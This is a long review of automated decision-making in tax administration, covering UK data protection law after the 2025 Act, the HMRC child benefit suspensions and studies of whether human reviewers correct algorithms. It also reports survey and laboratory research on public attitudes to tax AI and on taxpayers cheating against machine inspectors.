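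*Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) proposes an independent AI system, outside the tax authority, to check the data and legal reasoning behind automated decisions, look for bias and explain the results to taxpayers in plain language. People would still make the final decisions. The system could help Holt if she can't afford an adviser, and it could find patterns across thousands of cases that no individual reviewer would notice.

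But a second system can't find the real basis for a black box's decision any better than an officer can, unless it can access and test the model. It may also repeat the first system's mistake if both use the same faulty record. The proposal leaves open who would appoint the overseer, how it would get access to confidential tax data and whether HMRC would have to act on its findings.

There is good evidence that internal checks are not enough. Guglyuvatyy cites a finding by Australia's national audit office that 74% of the AI models in use at the Australian Taxation Office had no completed data ethics assessment. An outside body could at least insist that the authority finish such assessments before using a model.

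### What replaced Article 22 in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. EU law still prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, but UK law now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change is not retroactive.

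Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as a tax penalty does, HMRC must have safeguards that inform the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

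An organisation can't make a solely automated decision with such effects if it relies on Article 6(1)(ea) of the UK GDPR, one of the legal grounds for using personal data. It can use sensitive data in a solely automated decision if the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the personal data the decision is based on. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. If Holt mentioned her illness in an appeal, HMRC couldn't let a model use that information to reject the appeal unless these rules allowed it.

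A schedule to the Act also removes section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section required authorities to tell people in writing about solely automated decisions authorised by law, and gave those people one month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision that was not solely automated. The new law keeps human intervention but specifies in less detail what the person who intervenes must do. But it explicitly guarantees human intervention even when a statute authorises the decision, which the text of the EU's Article 22 does not.

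Ministers can fill in these details by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. They can add safeguards, but they can also declare that a certain kind of review counts as meaningful human involvement. If they decided that an officer's approval of a list of 7,000 names counted, for example, people on that list would lose the new safeguards. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator began consulting on updated guidance.

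HMRC may withhold the safeguards to avoid harming a criminal investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect does not have to request this review, unlike an ordinary taxpayer.

The new articles do not give HMRC any tax powers. A model that set penalties could comply with data protection law and still be unlawful because section 103 did not authorise it. Now that data protection law is more permissive, the limits of section 103 matter more.

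### The child benefit suspensions of 2025

HMRC also pays child benefit, a regular payment to families. Parents generally lose it if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025, HMRC used Home Office records of international travel to look for families who had emigrated but were still claiming. It stopped payments to about 23,500 families, many of whom had never moved abroad.

The travel records were incomplete. Suppose a mother in Belfast flies to Spain for a week with her children, returns through Dublin and drives home across the open Irish border. The records include her departure from the UK but not her return, so eight weeks later she appears to have emigrated. The records could also include flights that people booked but never took.

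HMRC held information that could have exposed many of these errors. Employers report their employees' pay and tax through the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system. If the mother's employer in Belfast was still reporting her wages every month, she had probably not moved to Spain. HMRC had compared the travel records with PAYE data in a pilot, but dropped this check when it extended the scheme, to speed up the process.

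HMRC then stopped the families' Child Benefit and sent letters asking parents to prove that they still lived in the UK. At the 2025–26 rates, a family with two children lost £43.30 a week, or about £173 over four weeks. HMRC later found that more than half of the families were still entitled to the benefit.

After the press and MPs took up the families' complaints, HMRC apologised, restored the PAYE check and reinstated payments. It also agreed to give parents a month to reply before stopping their money. The month to reply matters more than the PAYE check for parents who have no employer, because the check could miss them. A self-employed physiotherapist like Holt would not appear in PAYE as an employee, and neither would a parent who stayed at home with a baby.

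An official who saw only the travel record would probably have made the same mistake as the software. The family needed someone to check a second source, or ask them, before the payment stopped. The new safeguards in Article 22C would not have guaranteed this, because they allow human intervention to come after a decision has taken effect. Section 103 did not apply, because it covers taxation and child benefit is a social security payment.

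### HMRC's statements on AI and the Elsbury ruling

HMRC has said that when its use of AI could affect the outcome for a taxpayer, the results must be explainable and a human must be in the loop. That policy does not cover automated decisions based on fixed rules rather than AI, such as the £100 late-filing penalty, which no officer has to approve. The travel checks also only compared records, so the policy would not have reassured the families who lost their child benefit.

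Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025), a follow-up article by Nathwani, reports that HMRC mainly used AI to assess the risk in tax returns and repayment claims and to detect VAT fraud. It was also developing a language model to help staff answer taxpayers' questions. HMRC thought AI tools for automated decisions were still a few years away. HMRC's Professional Standards Committee, which advises on how it uses its powers, said many of the safeguards in Nathwani's paper, including extensive testing, were already in place. But HMRC has not published its internal checklists, and a taxpayer can't take HMRC to court for skipping one.

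A tribunal considered this secrecy in 2025. Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, had asked HMRC under freedom of information law about its use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to check claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first said it held relevant information but would not release it. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer could help people cheat. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, accepted this.

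In August 2025, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Elsbury. It found that HMRC had not shown convincingly how answering would harm tax collection, and that there was a strong public interest in openness. Secrecy could reduce trust and discourage companies from making legitimate claims. HMRC also could not credibly refuse to confirm or deny something it had already confirmed. The tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information and, if it did, to disclose it.

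The ruling does not bind other tribunals or require HMRC to reveal the thresholds of its risk filters. It also concerned general information about how HMRC works rather than an explanation of one person's case. Elsbury could use the ruling to learn whether officials used a language model, but a company whose claim for tax relief was rejected would still need HMRC to explain why.

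## Whether tax officials correct the algorithm

Human review protects taxpayers only if reviewers notice the software's errors and correct them. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose more productive audits than an algorithm did, but officials there were much worse than an algorithm at valuing property. In the United States, child welfare workers often rejected faulty risk scores, perhaps because they had their own information about each case.

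### Audit selection in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose which firms to audit at their discretion. The tax administration then let researchers choose about half the firms with an algorithm. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018) describes the plan for the first year. Inspectors proposed firms without seeing the algorithm's choices, and the algorithm then picked as many firms in each tax office as the inspectors had. The plan covered 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector carries out from the office. The researchers drew about a quarter of the short audits at random.

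The algorithm was a formula that people had written, not a machine-learning model. According to *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), inspectors needed to understand why the algorithm picked a firm, and there were too few digitised audit results to train a model well. The formula gave firms points for discrepancies between their tax returns and other records, and for anomalies compared with similar firms. For example, an importer that declared sales of 200 million CFA francs would score highly if customs records showed imports worth 300 million. An unusually low profit margin counted for less, because the firm might have had a bad year.

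*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either, although one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors is that they can use it to extract bribes.

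The estimates have changed considerably. The 2022 paper used partial data and found no significant difference in the payments inspectors demanded from firms. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that both methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the algorithm's shortfall at 89%. The 47% figure also appears in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, and World Bank staff have checked that the code produces the published results. The inspectors' advantage is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is less certain. Detected evasion may also not become revenue, because firms can dispute the findings or fail to pay.

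The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately. Customs and other outside records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 analysis, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records and less likely at firms without them. Inspectors may know things that no database shows, such as that a restaurant is full every night.

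Inspectors also preferred larger firms than the algorithm did. Their choices had 50% to 80% more declared revenue on average. Suppose one firm has sales of 1 billion francs and hides 2% of them, while another has sales of 500 million and hides 3%. The smaller firm is less honest, but an audit of it would uncover only 15 million francs, compared with 20 million at the larger firm.

It is harder to tell whether inspectors corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Their spreadsheets labelled the cases they had not chosen as "New methods", and they could leave a case unopened, although the head of the administration had urged them to follow the planned order. They may have dropped cases because they were weak or because they preferred their own. According to the 2024 abstract, observable differences between the cases can't explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits.

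This reluctance could also make the algorithm look worse than it was, because an audit that never takes place finds nothing. If inspectors completed 60 of every 100 audits they chose and 43 of every 100 that the algorithm chose, the algorithm's list would produce 28% less, even with the same amount found in every completed audit. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes implementation as the main bottleneck, whereas the researchers emphasise what inspectors know. Both probably contributed.

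Explaining the algorithm's choices had little effect on the results. For some randomly chosen short audits, the researchers gave inspectors the three main risks the formula had found or the data behind them. In the 2022 analysis, this information made inspectors more likely to open a case but did not significantly increase what they found.

### Property values in Dakar

A second experiment in Senegal had nearly the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a property tax census in Dakar, the capital. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials valued each property using their own judgement. In 47 others, an algorithm calculated the values from satellite images and details officials recorded on site. Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties for comparison.

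The algorithm reduced the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value by 45%. A version that used no information from officials was more accurate, reducing the gap by 56%, because officials had entered some details wrongly.

Officials undervalued expensive properties most. Under their valuations, the tax came to 3.8% of the annual rental value for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7% for the most expensive fifth, although the law implied 4.4% and 8.6%. When the researchers asked officials to value properties from photographs, the officials gave the same property a 31% lower value if told its owner was retired. They also undervalued expensive properties in this exercise, where they had nothing to gain, so Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the undervaluation to a lack of knowledge rather than collusion with owners.

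Officials did better than the algorithm only on the cheapest properties, which it was more likely to overvalue. The researchers suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and the rest to the algorithm alone. They used assessors' values both to build the algorithm and to test it, which some may object to, but it still outperformed officials on properties left out of its calibration and when the researchers rebuilt it with values from surveys.

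Two differences help explain why officials did well in the audit experiment and badly in the property one. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, while the property officials knew little about the market. The researchers also had 4,916 professional valuations for calibrating the property algorithm, but nobody had a comparable list of how much tax each firm was evading.

Evidence from other countries also shows that better predictions do not always improve enforcement. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate that replacing the 10% least promising audits in Italy with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate comes from past audits, so it does not test whether inspectors would put the same effort into cases chosen by a model. In an Indian state, machine learning accurately identified fake firms,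 but the International Growth Centre reports that this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model's targets did not always match violations that officials could legally act on, and the audit teams lacked resources.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested whether people rely too much on an algorithm. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that gave reason to doubt the prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

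The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. But participants could still have trusted both sources too much, which this comparison would not detect.

The experiment with 904 people also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern in their experiment, which took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. Some civil servants may also have guessed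 the experiment's purpose and answered more carefully than they would at work.

Officials can make a fair model unfair in practice by following its advice selectively. Suppose a tax model wrongly flags 100 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Officials clear 60 people from the majority but only 30 from the minority, because they find suspicion of the minority more plausible. They have corrected 90 mistakes, but 70 innocent people from the minority now face an audit, compared with 40 from the majority.

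### The case against relying on human oversight

Many laws treat a human reviewer as the main protection against faulty software. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Some restrict decisions based solely on an algorithm, others emphasise the official's freedom to depart from its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies rely on people to supervise algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

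If Green is right, these rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can defend a poor system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. In New South Wales, the daily approval of thousands of debtors at once made the system look safer but gave them little protection.

Green would let an agency use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions only if it first justified doing so in writing and showed evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review the justification, and the algorithm would need democratic approval before the agency could use it. A tax authority could publish how many errors its reviewers catch and still keep its risk filter's thresholds secret.

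The argument is strongest when the reviewer has no better information than the software. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot check whether it will come true, whereas an official reviewing Karin Holt's tax assessment can find out whether she refunded €2,000 to her patients. The official can therefore correct a mistake, but must first realise that there is something to check.

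### When reviewers rejected wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether workers correct an algorithm, though in child welfare rather than taxation. Workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. For some of the highest-risk cases, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

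The fault made the software read some information about families as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that reviewers don't simply obey a machine, but most of the displayed scores were correct or close to correct. A "wrong" score also meant one that the software had miscalculated, not one that misjudged the child's actual risk. The result therefore doesn't show that workers would notice a model that worked as designed but treated poor families too harshly. The researchers found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the racial and socio-economic disparities they measured.

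The workers had several advantages that a tax reviewer may lack. They could use information from the call and the family's records as well as the score. If the caller described a serious danger but the score was low, they had a reason to doubt the score. The county had run the hotline without the model until 2016, so staff had experience making these decisions themselves. The county also didn't expect them to follow the score in every case.

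Holt's reviewer may have only the website's figure, which matches the assessment. Phoning Holt would give the reviewer independent information similar to the hotline worker's. An IRS official who relies on a file assembled by the agency's AI agent may need a similar second source.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on software, while having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less. People can also become too distrustful of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, though giving them some control over its results can reduce this distrust. A tax authority therefore needs reviewers who neither accept nor reject software's advice out of habit.

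### What taxpayers and auditors want from an automated audit

Taxpayers and auditors can disagree about whether an official should be able to correct an automated result. For *Taxpayers' and Tax Auditors' Acceptance of Cooperative Automated Tax Audits*, Brezina, Eberhartinger and Zieser (2021) surveyed 331 taxpayers and 530 tax auditors about a system in which taxpayers upload detailed accounts and quickly receive an automatic assessment.

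The researchers varied four features in an experimental survey:

- data privacy
- transparency about how the algorithm works
- independence from tax advisers
- tax certainty, which means that a later audit cannot overturn the automatic assessment

Taxpayers cared most about tax certainty, though privacy and transparency also made them more willing to accept the system. Auditors were less willing to accept it when it ruled out later audits, and expected to lose some of their power to detect evasion. But taxpayers thought the system would make the tax authority more powerful and less trustworthy.

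If a shop owner uploads her accounts and the software calculates that she owes €8,000, tax certainty means that auditors can't change that amount later. She can spend the rest of her money without worrying that an auditor will demand more two years later. But auditors also can't correct the result if she uploaded a false invoice. The taxpayer's interest in a final answer therefore conflicts with the public's interest in a human check. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how much evasion auditors would miss.

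### How to measure whether review works

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the software's results that reviewers change. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose three tax offices each review 10,000 automated assessments and change 100 of them, an override rate of 1%.

| Invented results for 10,000 assessments | Careful reviewers | Inattentive reviewers | Overconfident reviewers |
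|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the software | 120 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Assessments that reviewers change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Software errors that reviewers correct | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Correct assessments that reviewers make wrong | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 900 | 70 |

The careful reviewers find 83% of the errors, while the inattentive ones find only 10%. The overconfident reviewers find 80% but introduce so many new errors that the office would do better without them. The override rate is the same in all three offices because it combines how often the software is wrong, how many errors reviewers catch and how often they change a correct result:

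Override rate = (software's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct results × share of those wrongly changed)

For the inattentive reviewers, this is 10% × 10% + 90% × 0%, or 1%. An authority that knows only the 1% cannot work out the other numbers.

The authority can directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting errors. It mixes 200 test cases with known errors into the normal work and makes sure none leads to a real bill. The careful reviewers should catch about 167 and the inattentive ones about 20. Adding test cases without errors would show how often reviewers change correct results. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a salary with an extra zero may still miss a website figure that leaves out refunds.

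In blind re-decision, a second official decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. This can find errors that the authority did not think to plant. If the authority re-examines 500 assessments that reviewers left unchanged, it should find about one error in the office with careful reviewers and about 45 in the office with inattentive reviewers. It also needs to sample the assessments that reviewers changed, or it will miss the 60 errors that the overconfident reviewers introduced.

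The second official needs enough time and, ideally, evidence from outside the file. If both officials use the website's gross figure for Holt, they will agree on the wrong tax. A hurried second look would have the same weakness as the random checks in Rhineland-Palatinate.

The effect of human review is harder to measure when officials decide whom to audit, because if an inspector drops a case, nobody learns whether the firm evaded tax. The authority could audit a random sample of the dropped cases. If these audits find as much evasion as the audits inspectors chose, the inspectors are not dropping the right cases. To make the comparison fair, the authority should assign the audits to officials who don't know how each case was selected.

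Successful objections show errors that reached taxpayers, and authorities usually already have data on them. But the success rate depends on who objects. If 50 objections succeed, the rate is 50% when 100 people object and 10% when 500 do, even though the authority has corrected the same number of mistakes. People who don't understand their bill or are afraid to dispute it are missing from both figures, and people who paid too little have no reason to object. A low success rate may also mean the officials handling objections rely on the same faulty records as the software.

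## How much tax work people would leave to AI

Support for automating tax work depends on the task. In Sweden, about three-quarters of people think it is appropriate for computers to make decisions about tax returns. In two Belgian experiments, people thought AI would be less biased than auditors in choosing whom to check for fraud, but those in the larger experiment still preferred auditors to make half the choices. People's opinions also do not always predict their behaviour. In some laboratory games, people cheated more when they believed a machine was checking them.

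### Choosing 100 people for a fraud check

*Survey experiment* (Decuypere and Van de Vijver, 2023) describes two vignette experiments about the Belgian tax administration. In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short scenario, so researchers can see how changing one detail affects their answers.

Participants read that auditors use their expertise to check tax returns, and that an AI system supports them with recommendations based on past fraud. They then imagined a round of fraud checks on 100 people. In one version, auditors chose 80 and AI chose 20. In another, auditors and AI each chose 50, and in a third, auditors chose 20 and AI chose 80. Each participant read only one version and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point.

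Participants answered some questions about whether the procedure was fair in general and others about procedural fairness, which is whether an authority makes decisions in a fair way, whatever the result. They judged whether the selection was ethical, accurate, consistent and free from bias.

The first experiment was a pilot with students and tax professionals, probably about 140 people, judging by its statistical tests. Participants rated freedom from bias at 3.87 on average when auditors made most of the choices and 4.88 when AI did. The gap is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary).

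Participants also said what share of the choices they would ideally give to AI. Students averaged 55% and professionals 72%, although Decuypere and Van de Vijver had expected professionals to be more sceptical. Professionals may know from experience how unevenly auditors choose cases, or they may trust software too readily. The answers don't show which explanation is right, because nobody in the experiment had to check an AI system's work.

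The second experiment had 2,366 participants and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

| Who chooses the 100 people | Average rating for freedom from bias | Average rating for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors 80, AI 20 | 4.42 | 4.36 |
| Auditors 50, AI 50 | 4.63 | 4.47 |
| Auditors 20, AI 80 | 4.82 | 4.64 |

*Towards Sustainable Tax Relations* (Kirchler, 2023) reports that all these differences are statistically significant except the one in consistency between the first two rows. But they are modest. The rise from 4.42 to 4.82 is about a third of a standard deviation. A random person who read the mostly-AI version would give a higher rating than a random person who read the mostly-auditor version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

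People thought AI was less biased, but AI's share of the work did not significantly affect how fair they considered the whole procedure in either experiment.

Some participants in the second experiment also read that the administration was, or was not, open about the data its AI used. Others also read a reason for the openness or secrecy, such as that secrecy would stop people from evading detection. Neither the statement nor the reason affected the ratings. Transparency did matter to taxpayers in the survey by Brezina, Eberhartinger and Zieser, perhaps because the system in that survey would assess their own accounts. The Belgian result is also limited evidence about explanations of individual decisions, because a general statement about openness would not tell Karin Holt that her bill came from the booking website's gross figure.

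In *Fairness perceptions of AI use by tax administration*, the public record of their data, Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2024) report that trust in the tax administration and attitudes towards AI explained most of the variation in the ratings. A larger role for AI improved the ratings more among people with little trust in the administration than among those with a lot. The difference, though small, makes sense if distrustful people suspect auditors of unfairly targeting certain taxpayers, because they would then have more to gain from software that limits auditors' choices.

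### Why people might still want auditors to choose half

Participants in the second experiment preferred an equal split between auditors and AI, although they disagreed widely. People can think AI is less biased and still want auditors involved, because bias is only one consideration in choosing whom to check. Kirchler credits automated selection with consistency and freedom from emotion, and human selection with expertise, intuition and attention to special cases. If a bakery's profits fall by half, software that has learned from past fraud may flag the return, while a local auditor may know that roadworks closed the street for six months.

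A mixture can also find more fraud than either method alone, even if AI is better on average. Both auditors and AI would presumably start with the cases they consider most suspicious, so their later choices are likely to be weaker. Suppose AI's first 50 choices uncover 30 frauds and its next 30 uncover only 9. The auditors' first 20 choices uncover 12 frauds and their next 30 uncover 13. If nobody appears on both lists, the results are:

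- AI chooses 80 and auditors choose 20: 39 + 12 = 51 frauds
- AI and auditors choose 50 each: 30 + 25 = 55 frauds

AI finds more fraud than auditors do in the first 50 cases, but the equal split still works better than giving AI 80.

The participants also had no strong reason to exclude auditors. Even the version in which auditors made most of the choices scored 4.42 for freedom from bias, slightly better than neutral. Because people disagreed so much, the preference for an equal split describes the group's average better than it describes individual preferences. If half wanted AI to choose 20 people and half wanted it to choose 80, the average would be 50 even though nobody preferred that number.

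The scenario was about choosing people for a check, which is not a final decision about their tax. Someone AI picked could still show an auditor that their return was correct. People might want more human involvement in decisions to impose a penalty or seize money, where a mistake does immediate harm.

Auditors chose at least 20 of the 100 people in every version, so the experiments did not test selection by AI alone. Auditors and the software divided the list, and auditors did not review the AI's choices, so support for an equal split does not show that people want a human in the loop.

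It is unclear how well the second sample reflects the population. The data record describes it both as representative of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and as a convenience sample from a database of 100,000 people. Such a sample can match the population in age and sex but still be, for example, more comfortable with technology. This matters more for the preferred share of AI than for the comparison between versions, because people were randomly assigned the version they read.

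Half is a large share compared with what people want AI to have elsewhere in government. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* reports three UK studies in which people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. They preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. The studies covered various public decisions, many of which may involve more disagreement about values than choosing whom to check for fraud.

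### Decisions on tax returns in Sweden

*Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) uses a Swedish survey that asked about decisions themselves. The SOM Institute, a survey organisation at the University of Gothenburg, collected the 1,801 responses used in the paper in autumn 2024. It had written to 3,750 randomly selected residents aged 16 to 90. Random selection makes the survey a better guide to national opinion than the Belgian samples, although about half of those contacted did not reply and people in their early twenties replied least often.

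The survey compared tax returns with applications for citizenship and for income support, a means-tested payment for people who can't support themselves. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed fully or to some extent with each statement.

| Statement about decisions by computers instead of officials | Tax returns | Income support | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are appropriate | 76.6% | 28.6% | 24.7% |
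| They are more legally secure | 72.4% | 45.9% | 36.3% |
| They are more impartial | 79.3% | 66.8% | 64.6% |
| They give less consideration to people's situation | 74.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| They are less transparent | 70.5% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| They mean more work for the individual | 41.0% | 46.8% | 46.9% |

In each of the three areas, about three-quarters of people expected computers to give less consideration to individual circumstances. Since they expected this in taxation too, it can't explain why they accepted software for taxation and rejected it in the other areas. They probably thought circumstances mattered less to a tax return. An employee's tax mostly follows from figures the employer has already reported, whereas an official who decides on income support has to judge what an applicant needs.

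Expectations differed most on legal security, the researchers' measure of whether decisions are consistent and predictable. Most people thought computers would improve it for tax returns but not for the other two. Sundberg and colleagues point out that the Swedish Tax Agency is fairly well trusted and that most adults have filed a return, which in the simplest case only means confirming figures already on the form.

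Support was often qualified, with 31.7% fully agreeing that computers should make tax decisions and 44.9% agreeing to some extent. The question covered tax returns as a whole, without separating routine assessments from disputes or penalties. A person may be happy for software to calculate tax on a salary but want an official to consider an illness before imposing a fine. For someone like Holt, whose return contains an unusual but correct figure, the main risk is the expected loss of individual consideration.

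Almost 77% of respondents did not know that computers already made some public-sector decisions. Sweden has made it easier to automate tax decisions by removing the requirement to name a decision-maker for automated decisions. In Finland, one of the Ombudsman's main objections was that no person was clearly responsible for them.

The Swedish questions used the word "computers" rather than "AI", and Sundberg and colleagues think the answers might have been slightly different with the newer term. The results therefore apply more to the rule-based software that issues most automated assessments than to a machine-learning model that predicts fraud.

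### Whether promises of human oversight increase trust

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, used two survey experiments in Belgium to test whether promising human involvement, or other safeguards, would increase people's trust in government AI projects. Their scenario described three federal government projects, only one of which concerned tax. The first looked for damaged roads, the second predicted which tax returns were likely to be fraudulent so that inspectors could concentrate on them, and the third tracked crowds through their mobile phones to predict where emergency services might be needed.

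All participants also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear why a program made a particular decision. One of the experiments then divided its participants into eight groups. A control group received no further information, and the other seven read about one or more of three safeguards: human oversight, checks for discrimination and secure records of who had used the data.

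The text on human oversight was fairly demanding. It promised that people would always be involved in decisions based on AI, and that officials who understood the technology would thoroughly evaluate its results, rather than just sign them off, before anyone took a final decision.

Even so, the promise made little difference to people's trust in the projects, their support for them or their willingness to share data. Information about discrimination checks and secure records may have had a small positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider that result robust. The other experiment tested legal supervision, ethical rules and limits on data collection in 12 groups. According to preliminary results in *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, none of the groups that read about these safeguards differed significantly from the control group. GOVTRUST, the research centre at the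 University of Antwerp where the researchers work, lists the article they published on this evidence in 2023, *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*

People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better than the safeguards did. People who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less, as did those who felt they belonged to a group that faces discrimination. One participant remembered losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between the participant and their mother, and reading a paragraph about careful officials is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

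These results don't show that people are indifferent to human oversight. The description of the tax project mentioned inspectors, so even the control group may have assumed that a person would examine suspicious returns. Participants also gave their opinion of all three projects together, and few people would insist on human review for potholes. An experiment about tax alone, in which one group read that no official would look at the case, would give a clearer answer.

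People may also doubt that governments will keep such promises. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across OECD member countries in which 37% of people were confident that government agencies using AI would keep human oversight and final decisions in critical areas, while 36% were not. Only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, compared with 43% who expected services better suited to individual needs. The questions covered government as a whole, so opinions of tax authorities could be more favourable, as they are in Sweden for decisions on returns.

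The OECD also found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This is compatible with the Belgian finding that distrustful people saw a greater improvement when AI took over more of the selection, because they can expect less from the authority overall and still prefer that its software do the selecting rather than its auditors.

### Whether people cheat more when a machine checks them

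What people say about automated checks may differ from how they respond to them. In *Evading the algorithm*, Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023) recruited 300 people online for a game about tax evasion. In each round, players chose whether to underreport their taxes. Those who underreported gained 5 tokens if the inspector didn't check and lost 10 if the inspector did. Those who reported honestly neither gained nor lost tokens. The tokens affected a small cash bonus.

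Everyone played 15 rounds against each of three supposed inspectors, in random order. The researchers described one as a human, one as a simple algorithm and one as a complex AI that imitated human decisions. All three used the same sets of decisions recorded in an earlier experiment, so only the description differed. The table shows how often players evaded tax.

| Rounds | Human inspector | Simple algorithm | Complex AI |
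|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 34.1% | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| 16–30 | 30.0% | 37.2% | 32.5% |
| 31–45 | 27.6% | 34.2% | 28.2% |

The first 15 rounds give the clearest comparison because players had not yet met another kind of inspector. In those rounds, evasion was 10 to 12 percentage points higher against the machines than against the human. By the last 15 rounds, the gap between the human and the complex AI had almost disappeared, but players still evaded more often against the simple algorithm.

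The extra evasion was unprofitable because the inspectors checked in roughly 40% to 60% of rounds. Even at 40%, someone who evaded ten times would gain 30 tokens from the six unchecked rounds and lose 40 in the other four. Players didn't know these rates, and they may have underestimated the machines at first or felt less guilty about deceiving a computer. Evasion against the complex AI later fell, perhaps because players came to see it as more capable, but the game can't separate this from a change in how they felt about cheating it.

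Players rated the computer as more objective and slightly fairer than the human, but said they preferred a human inspector. As in the Belgian experiments, people could think the machine was fair without wanting it to do all the work.

Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, found that the effect of a machine auditor depends on whether people know how it checks them. In their experiment, 170 students in Germany each drew a card in private and could lie about its number, reporting anything from 1 to 6. Almost all the cards showed a 2. One winner in each session received €15 times the number reported, subject to a possible check. Higher reports were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalized.

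A student with a 2 would receive €30 for an honest report. Reporting a 6 gave a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of a check and penalty that cut the prize to €15. The average prize for lying was €60, so it was profitable for anyone willing to take the risk. The experimenter carried out the checks in some groups, and a computer program applied the same rules in others. Some groups knew the rules, while others knew only that a check and a reduced prize were possible.

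When students knew the rules, about 48% lied to the human and 49% to the machine, and by similar amounts. When the rules were secret, 40% lied to the human and 58% to the machine. That difference could be due to chance, but the liars also exaggerated more when the machine did the checking. Under secret rules, almost half of the students checked by the machine reported a 6, compared with about a fifth of those checked by a human. The groups had only 38 to 48 members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

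The students thought humans made more mistakes and had more discretion than machines, but they were split about evenly on which they would prefer to check their reports. Unlike the game with tokens, this experiment showed no sign of a general preference for a human.

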